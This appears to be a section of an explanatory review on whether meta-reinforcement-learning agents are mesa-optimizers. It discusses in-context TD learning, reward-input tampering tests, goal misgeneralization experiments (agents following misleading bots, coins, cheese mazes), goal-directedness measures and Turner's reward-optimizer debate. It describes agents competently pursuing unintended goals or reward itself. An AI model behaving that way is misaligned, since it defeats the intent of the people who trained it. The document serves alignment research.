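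A bandit arm is a simple case because it has only one state, which we can describe with $\phi = 1$, and with $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward matters. If the record contains a win, a loss and another win, and $\alpha = 1/2$, the estimate starts at 0 and becomes 0.33 after one layer, 0.50 after two and 0.58 after three. With more layers, it would approach the average of 0.67. Each layer of this transformer goes through the entire record, whereas the value learner from the two-pull game updates its score once per pull.

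A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues therefore trained a three-layer transformer, starting from random weights, on 4,000 randomly generated tasks. Averaged over 30 runs, the trained weights closely matched the ones in the proof, apart from their scale. Training only pushed the network towards accurate estimates, so the network could have learned another method. The match is strong evidence that it learned the method in the proof, because it comes from the weights.

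They also proved that transformers can implement three other algorithms of this kind, but they leave open whether training would find them. For TD, their theory of training covers only a single layer. It shows that if the weights reach a certain family, which includes weights that implement TD, training will keep them there, but it doesn't show that they will reach it. The tasks also had to vary, since in-context TD did not appear when the transition probabilities or the state descriptions were the same in every task.

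The set-up made TD easier to learn than it would be for most agents. Each column of the input already contained a state, the next state and the reward, which are what a TD update needs. The training method was also TD. The main experiment used a simplified form of attention, but additional experiments with standard attention led to the same overall conclusion.

More importantly, the network estimates values but never chooses an action, so it is at most a borderline optimizer, like the value learner. Unlike the value learner's update, TD isn't gradient descent when $\gamma$ is above zero, because it ignores how a change in $w$ affects the estimate for the next state. An agent could use its value estimates to compare actions, but that would require another mechanism, and these experiments don't test for one.

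### Reflections written as text

Language agents can write down what they have learned between attempts, but what they write may not show how they chose what to do. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes MR-Search, an agent trained to answer questions using a search engine. After each answer, it writes a reflection and tries again, with its earlier attempts and reflections in its input. It receives no reward after training, but it did better than comparable agents, with average relative improvements of 9.2% to 19.3%. "Search" here means looking up documents, which isn't the internal search that makes something a mesa-optimizer. A reflection that listed three possible approaches and picked one would look like a comparison of options, but training rewards correct answers, not accurate descriptions of how the network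 chose them. The network might have settled on an approach before it wrote the list, or its next attempt might depend on something in its activations that the text leaves out. The reflection may also affect the next attempt, since the network reads it before trying again. Researchers could test this by rewriting the reflection to favour a different approach and seeing whether the agent follows it.

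## Looking for a represented objective

An agent that searches is a mesa-optimizer only if its search uses an objective that the network represents. This is harder to check in a meta-RL agent than in most trained agents, because a meta-RL agent usually receives its reward as an input. In ordinary reinforcement learning, reward changes the weights but the network doesn't normally see it. When the network does see it, there are at least four possible accounts of what the agent is doing:

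- It pursues the observed reward, acting to make the number it receives as large as possible.
- It pursues a fixed goal that it acquired in training, such as reaching a certain kind of object.
- It works out a new goal in each task, from rewards and other clues, and pursues that.
- It represents no goal and follows rules such as repeating whatever came before a high number.

Interfering with the reward input can help separate these accounts. Suppose an agent trains in mazes with several coloured doors. In each maze, one door, usually the green one, gives a reward of 1 and the others give nothing. Once the agent has found that the green door gives the reward in its current maze, an experimenter can blank out the reward input, reverse it so that green shows 0 and the other doors show 1, or detach it from the doors so that the reward appears in an empty corner.

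| What the agent pursues | Reward blank | Reward reversed | Reward detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observed reward | Leaves the green door, if it reads a blank as 0 | Goes to another door | Goes to the corner, once it has found the reward there |
| A fixed goal of reaching green doors | Keeps going to the green door | Keeps going to the green door | Keeps going to the green door |
| A goal inferred in each task | Keeps going to the green door while the inference lasts | Probably goes to another door | Goes to the corner only if it can infer a goal of that kind |
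| Nothing; it repeats rewarded actions | Leaves the green door | Goes to another door | Goes to the corner, once it has found the reward there |

A fixed goal is easy to recognize in these tests, but they can't distinguish an agent that pursues the observed reward from one that only repeats rewarded actions, because the two behave the same way. Only the agent that pursues reward would have an objective for a search to use.

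### A bandit with an inverted display

The two-pull game has the same problem. Suppose the experimenter inverts the first result, so that a win on the unknown arm shows 0 and a loss shows 1. After a real win, the planner lowers its estimate for that arm to 1/3 and takes the known arm. The three-line table also takes the known arm, because that is its entry for a loss. Both therefore switch after a real win and stay after a real loss. Their expected real winnings are 0.942, the lowest of any plan.

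In a longer game, the inversion can come halfway through. Suppose one arm wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, and the display is inverted after 50 of 100 pulls. A win-stay rule keeps the same arm after a displayed 1 and switches after a 0. In the first half, it settles into using the better arm 80% of the time and wins $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%$ of its pulls. After the inversion, the better arm shows a 1 only 20% of the time, so the rule soon uses the worse arm 80% of the time. Its real win rate falls to 32%, while its displayed win rate is still 68%.

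A planner that maximizes the displayed number and allows for changing payouts also moves to the worse arm. It switches back less often than the win-stay rule, but so would a rule based on the last ten results. Leaving the better arm is therefore not evidence of a represented objective.

Switching arms when the display is inverted isn't even evidence that the agent cares about the display. If the display is its only source of information, an inversion looks exactly like the two arms swapping payouts. An agent that pursued real winnings would also switch arms, provided its training had included swaps and no inverted displays.

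The experimenter can separate these two goals only if the agent has another clue, such as coins it can see falling into a tray. If training always paired a coin with a displayed 1, the experimenter can invert the display and leave the coins unchanged. An agent that stays with the better arm is following the coins, and one that leaves it is following the display. But a win-stay rule can use either clue, so this test shows which clue the agent follows, but not whether it represents an objective.

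A better test changes the value of an outcome before the agent has experienced the new reward. Suppose one arm gives red coins, the other gives blue coins, and a light shows which colour is rewarded. The agent learns which arm gives which colour, and then the light changes. An agent that evaluates each arm by the coins it will produce can switch immediately, while a win-stay rule switches only after a loss. A compiled rule that used both the light and the agent's memory could also switch immediately, so the test would have to use combinations of colours and lights that were absent from training.

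### Hubinger's proposal

In 2019 Hubinger proposed training an agent that sees its previous reward, changing the observed reward at test time, and measuring how far the agent keeps optimizing the old reward rather than switching to the new one. He suggested using an LSTM or a transformer so that the agent could keep track of its return over several steps. He also proposed comparing this agent with one that never sees its reward and one that sees in advance the reward each action would bring.

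The aim was to distinguish two ways a network can come to have an objective. With "internalization", training puts the objective into the network, so the agent should keep pursuing the old reward or do badly on both the old and new rewards. With "modeling", the network's objective refers to something it observes, so the agent should fail on the old reward and succeed on the new one.

It isn't clear that anyone has run the full experiment. The first half is standard practice in meta-RL, and anyone with a trained RL² agent could do the second. But the most likely result, that the agent follows the changed reward, would be little evidence of mesa-optimization. It would be interesting in an ordinary agent, which can do well without using a reward input. But a meta-RL agent usually has to use its reward to adapt, and even the three-line table follows whatever result it is given. A meta-RL agent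 that ignored the changed reward would be more informative, because this would suggest that it relies on something else.

### An agent that follows the wrong partner

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) describes an agent that does ignore its reward in this way. The agent has to visit coloured spheres in a simulated 3D world, in an order that changes between episodes. It gains reward for a correct sphere and loses reward for a wrong one. During training, a partner bot often visits the spheres in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it and remember the order after the bot disappears.

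Shah and colleagues then paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following it and did far worse than a random policy. The agent's observations included its past reward, so it had the information to notice the problem.

In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2022) describe the agent they built, which has an LSTM memory, adapts with fixed weights, and observes its own reward, as in the 2016 set-ups. This makes it a meta-RL agent in the sense used here. They report two related failures. When the bot led correctly for 900 steps and then went wrong, the agent kept following it. When the bot led wrongly and then disappeared, the agent repeated the wrong route by itself.

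In a simpler experiment, with four spheres in a small flat world, the same design eventually learned to try different orders and use reward to find the right one without the bot. The agent that follows anti-experts, by contrast, trained in worlds that grew harder as it improved, so the bot stayed useful. Its training also included the extra task of predicting where the bot was, but never rewarded it for following the bot.

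The result counts against the account in which the agent simply pursues the observed reward, and it is also hard to explain by a rule of repeating rewarded actions. But it doesn't show that the agent has a goal of following the bot, because a planner that pursued reward could make the same mistake if it had the wrong beliefs. The bots in training were almost always reliable, so the planner might attribute its penalties to its own mistakes. If it started with odds of one in a million that the bot was misleading, and each penalty was ten times as likely with a misleading bot, it would need six penalties to reach even odds. If training had led it to rule out misleading bots completely, no number of penalties would change that belief.

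There is only weak evidence from inside the network. Bhoopchand and colleagues found a "goal neuron" that becomes active when the agent enters a sphere and stays active while it is inside, regardless of the reward the agent receives. The neuron might be part of a representation of the goal of reaching spheres, but it might equally be a detector for being inside one, which an agent would need whatever its goal.

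Bhoopchand and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the agent remembers a path through space or the order of the colours. They suggest moving the spheres when the bot disappears. An agent that remembers a path would go to the old positions, while one that remembers the order would find the spheres in their new positions. This seems a good test of what the agent has inferred about the task, though the agent could have inferred an order and still follow it by habit.

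### Why behaviour fits many objectives

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. In one, the researchers trained an agent on a platform game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

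They also built a version of Barnett's thought experiment about keys and chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, and only opening chests brought reward. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent usually collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests. The experiment shows that training can produce a misdirected policy, but because the agents were feedforward networks without memory, it doesn't show how an agent that adapts in context uses its reward.

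Langosco and colleagues infer an agent's behavioural objective by asking how well each possible reward function $R$ predicts the observed trajectory $\tau$:

$$\eta(R \mid \tau) \propto p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

Here $\eta(R)$ is the probability assigned to $R$ before observing the agent, and $p(\tau \mid R)$ is the probability that an agent pursuing $R$ would behave as observed. In the coin game, "move right" and "move to a tall wall" predict nearly the same behaviour when the wall is always on the right. If both give that behaviour a probability of 0.9, observing it does not change their relative probabilities. Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right".

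The two-pull game has a similar ambiguity. The table's choices are the only ones that maximize expected winnings, but they also maximize the chance of winning both pulls. Pulling the unknown arm twice wins both pulls with probability 1/3, while pulling the known arm twice does so with probability $0.55^2 = 0.3025$. After a loss on the first pull, winning both is impossible, so the two arms are equally good for this goal.

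The two goals favour different choices if the known arm wins with probability 0.57. Pulling it twice then gives higher expected winnings (1.14 against 1.118), but starting with the unknown arm gives a better chance of winning both pulls (0.333 against 0.325). An experimenter could use this case to find out which goal better describes a network's behaviour. This would narrow down the behavioural objective without showing that the network has a mesa-objective, because the network might contain only a threshold for the known arm's win probability, at 0.556 for expected winnings or 0.577 for winning both.

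Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without requiring the model to have an internal representation of a goal. One of their experiments shows how a goal can remain undetermined even when training contains information about it. An agent in a grid world gained reward for apples, lost reward when monsters caught it, and could pick up shields for protection. During its 25-step training episodes, monsters were nearly always present, so collecting shields first worked well. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting too many shields after the monsters were gone. It had never received a reward for a shield, but always preferring shields and preferring them only when monsters were near had produced similar results in training.

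An observer can also infer an objective that training never used. Rentschler and Roberts trained a bandit agent without credit for reward in later episodes, and it still explored. Someone who watched it and assumed that it was choosing rationally would probably conclude that it valued later reward.

Whether an objective is represented or only behavioural matters for choosing remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with one model of how the world changes and another of reward. Improving the world model would normally make the policy more reliable, but if the reward model is biased, the same improvement could make the policy better at pursuing the wrong goal. This argument assumes that the objective is separate from the rest of the policy, and competent behaviour alone does not show that it is.

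More recent work has focused on preventing the behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the highest average return with training to minimize the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible return. Suppose the coin is away from the end in 1% of training levels, and a policy that runs to the end loses a full point in those levels. Its average loss is 0.01, so training for average return may count it as good enough. Its worst-case regret is 1, so minimizing that regret would rule it out.

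The paper proves that goal misgeneralization is possible when training approximately maximizes average return, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst-case regret. In its grid-world experiments, current regret-based methods were more robust than ordinary training on randomized levels, although they didn't always find the policy the theory describes. Ordinary training can sometimes learn from rare levels too. In the coin game, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced goal misgeneralization by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Both results concern the agent's behavior, so neither shows whether the improved agent represents the right objective.

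### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) introduces maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), a measure of how strongly behaviour indicates a goal. MEG builds on Dennett's intentional stance. It compares two predictions of an agent's actions, one based on a proposed utility function $U$ and the other on random choice.

A goal doesn't fully determine an agent's actions, because the agent may be more or less competent. For each level of competence, they therefore use the most random policy that achieves the corresponding expected utility. In standard decision problems, this gives a family of policies $\pi_\beta$, where a higher $\beta$ makes high-value actions more likely and a negative $\beta$ favours low-value ones. The measure uses whichever $\beta$ predicts the agent's policy $\pi$ best:

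$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \left(\log \pi_\beta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \frac{1}{n_t}\right)\right],$$

where $n_t$ is the number of actions available at step $t$.

In one example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction of its moves has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for one choice between two actions.

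In the two-pull game, perfect play scores $2 \times 0.69$, or about 1.39, with respect to winnings. The planner and the table get the same score because they make the same choices. So does an agent that plays as badly as possible, since MEG treats reliably minimizing a utility function as just as goal-directed as maximizing it. With an inverted first display, both mechanisms therefore still score 1.39 with respect to real winnings, although they now win only 0.942 on average. (MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such policies a negative score.)

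If the experimenter doesn't know the goal, MEG can search a set of utility functions for the one that best predicts the agent's behaviour. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the rewarding region from one square to as many as four. The optimal policy's MEG score for the true reward fell, because more policies could do well by chance. Its score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high, because the policy always went to the nearest rewarding squares and so looked strongly directed at only those squares. The goal that best explains the behaviour can therefore be narrower than the one that produced it.

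Another of their results bears on whether an agent pursues the displayed number or the payout. If a choice can affect a later variable only through an earlier one, the agent scores at least as high for the earlier variable as for the later one. A bandit player's choices normally affect the display only through the payout, so a player that pursues the displayed number will score at least as high for the payout. To learn which one the player pursues, the experimenter has to break the link between payout and display.

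The score also depends heavily on which variables the experimenter includes. Any deterministic policy looks fully goal-directed towards its own actions if the set of utility functions is large enough. Leaving out the variable an agent pursues can make the score misleadingly low. The score can also change when the agent meets new situations. MacDermott and colleagues think mechanistic methods might avoid some of these problems, and they hope to apply MEG to utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input.

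### Editing a goal inside a network

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked inside one of the networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In training, a piece of cheese was always in the top-right $5 \times 5$ squares of a maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

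Its choice between these was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes separated, always guessing "cheese" would have been right 71.4% of the time, and a simple model using three distances was right 82.4% of the time. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the choice even after the analysis controlled for the number of steps to it. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals, and that the situation determines which one.

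About halfway through the network, they found 11 channels, out of 128, with high activations at the location of the cheese. To test whether the network uses them, they replaced the activations in these channels with those from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11%. So the channels affect behaviour mainly, but not entirely, through the cheese's location.

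Setting just one of the network's 32,768 activations to a high value could also redirect the agent, which then often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. This control was only partial, and it was weaker for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Editing all 11 channels worked slightly better, but moving the real cheese worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

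This is good evidence that the network represents a target. But the channels seem to represent where the cheese is, which isn't the same as a preference for reaching it. An agent that avoided cheese would need the same information. Another of their edits supports this reading. They took the difference between the network's activations with and without the cheese and subtracted it during a run. This made the agent less likely to go to the cheese, but often had the same effect as removing the cheese from view. Adding the difference did not make the agent more likely to go to the cheese.

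The evidence for a represented objective would be stronger if an edit made the network avoid the cheese, or seek another object, without changing its information about the maze. Even then, the objective would be a mesa-objective only if the network used it in a search. The cheese-tracking channels could instead feed a rule that moves the agent towards the nearest active point without any search, as a guided missile follows its target.

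A similar experiment on a meta-RL agent could use mazes in which the colour of the rewarding door changes from task to task. After the first episode, the experimenter would replace the agent's record of the rewarding colour with one from another task and leave its record of the maze unchanged. If the agent then took an efficient route to the door of the substituted colour, including from places it hadn't visited, this would suggest that it represents a goal it inferred in the current task. The maze network can't provide this evidence, because it is feedforward and has no memory of earlier rewards.

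### Heuristics instead of a stored objective

Alex Turner, who supervised the maze project, thinks trained policies are often better described as collections of heuristics triggered by particular situations than as maximizers of one stored objective. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argued that reward changes the network during training by strengthening whatever computations led to it, so the trained network will not necessarily value reward for its own sake.

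He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. If an agent is rewarded for eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza over the pizza without the reward. A reward optimizer need not represent reward explicitly or search for it, so it need not be a mesa-optimizer. A mesa-optimizer could also pursue pizza rather than reward, in which case it would not be a reward optimizer.

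The maze network gives Turner's view some support, but an agent with a single objective could also switch between goals. Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to both the cheese and the corner, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. If the corner is 10 steps away, its discounted value is 0.35. The agent would go to cheese 5 steps away, which has a value of 0.59, but would choose the corner over cheese 15 steps away, which has a value of 0.21. The influence of straight-line distance is harder to explain, because an accurate planner's choice would depend only on the number of steps. That influence could come from a heuristic triggered by nearby cheese, but it could also come from a planner that estimates distances roughly.

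The main reply to Turner is that his argument covers too few algorithms. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the optimization target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. AlphaZero, for example, evaluates possible moves by their predicted results before choosing one. Turner later added a note that his essay addresses model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. Others expect capable agents to plan, so they doubt that these methods cover the systems that matter most.

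Meta-RL complicates the dispute because the agent uses its observed reward to choose actions. Doors, coins and spheres may change between tasks, but the reward input always indicates success, so it would be a natural goal for a network to learn. The agent that follows anti-experts shows that this needn't happen. It kept following the bot even though doing so reduced its observed reward, as one would expect of a learned habit. But the bot had been unusually reliable in training, so an agent that could rely only on reward might behave differently.

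Turner's restriction to model-free methods also applies to the algorithm that trains the network, which may differ from the one the network runs. The Sokoban networks learned to search although their training was model-free. If a meta-RL network learned to plan in the same way and used its observed reward to evaluate plans, it could be a reward maximizer even though Turner's argument covers the algorithm that trained it.
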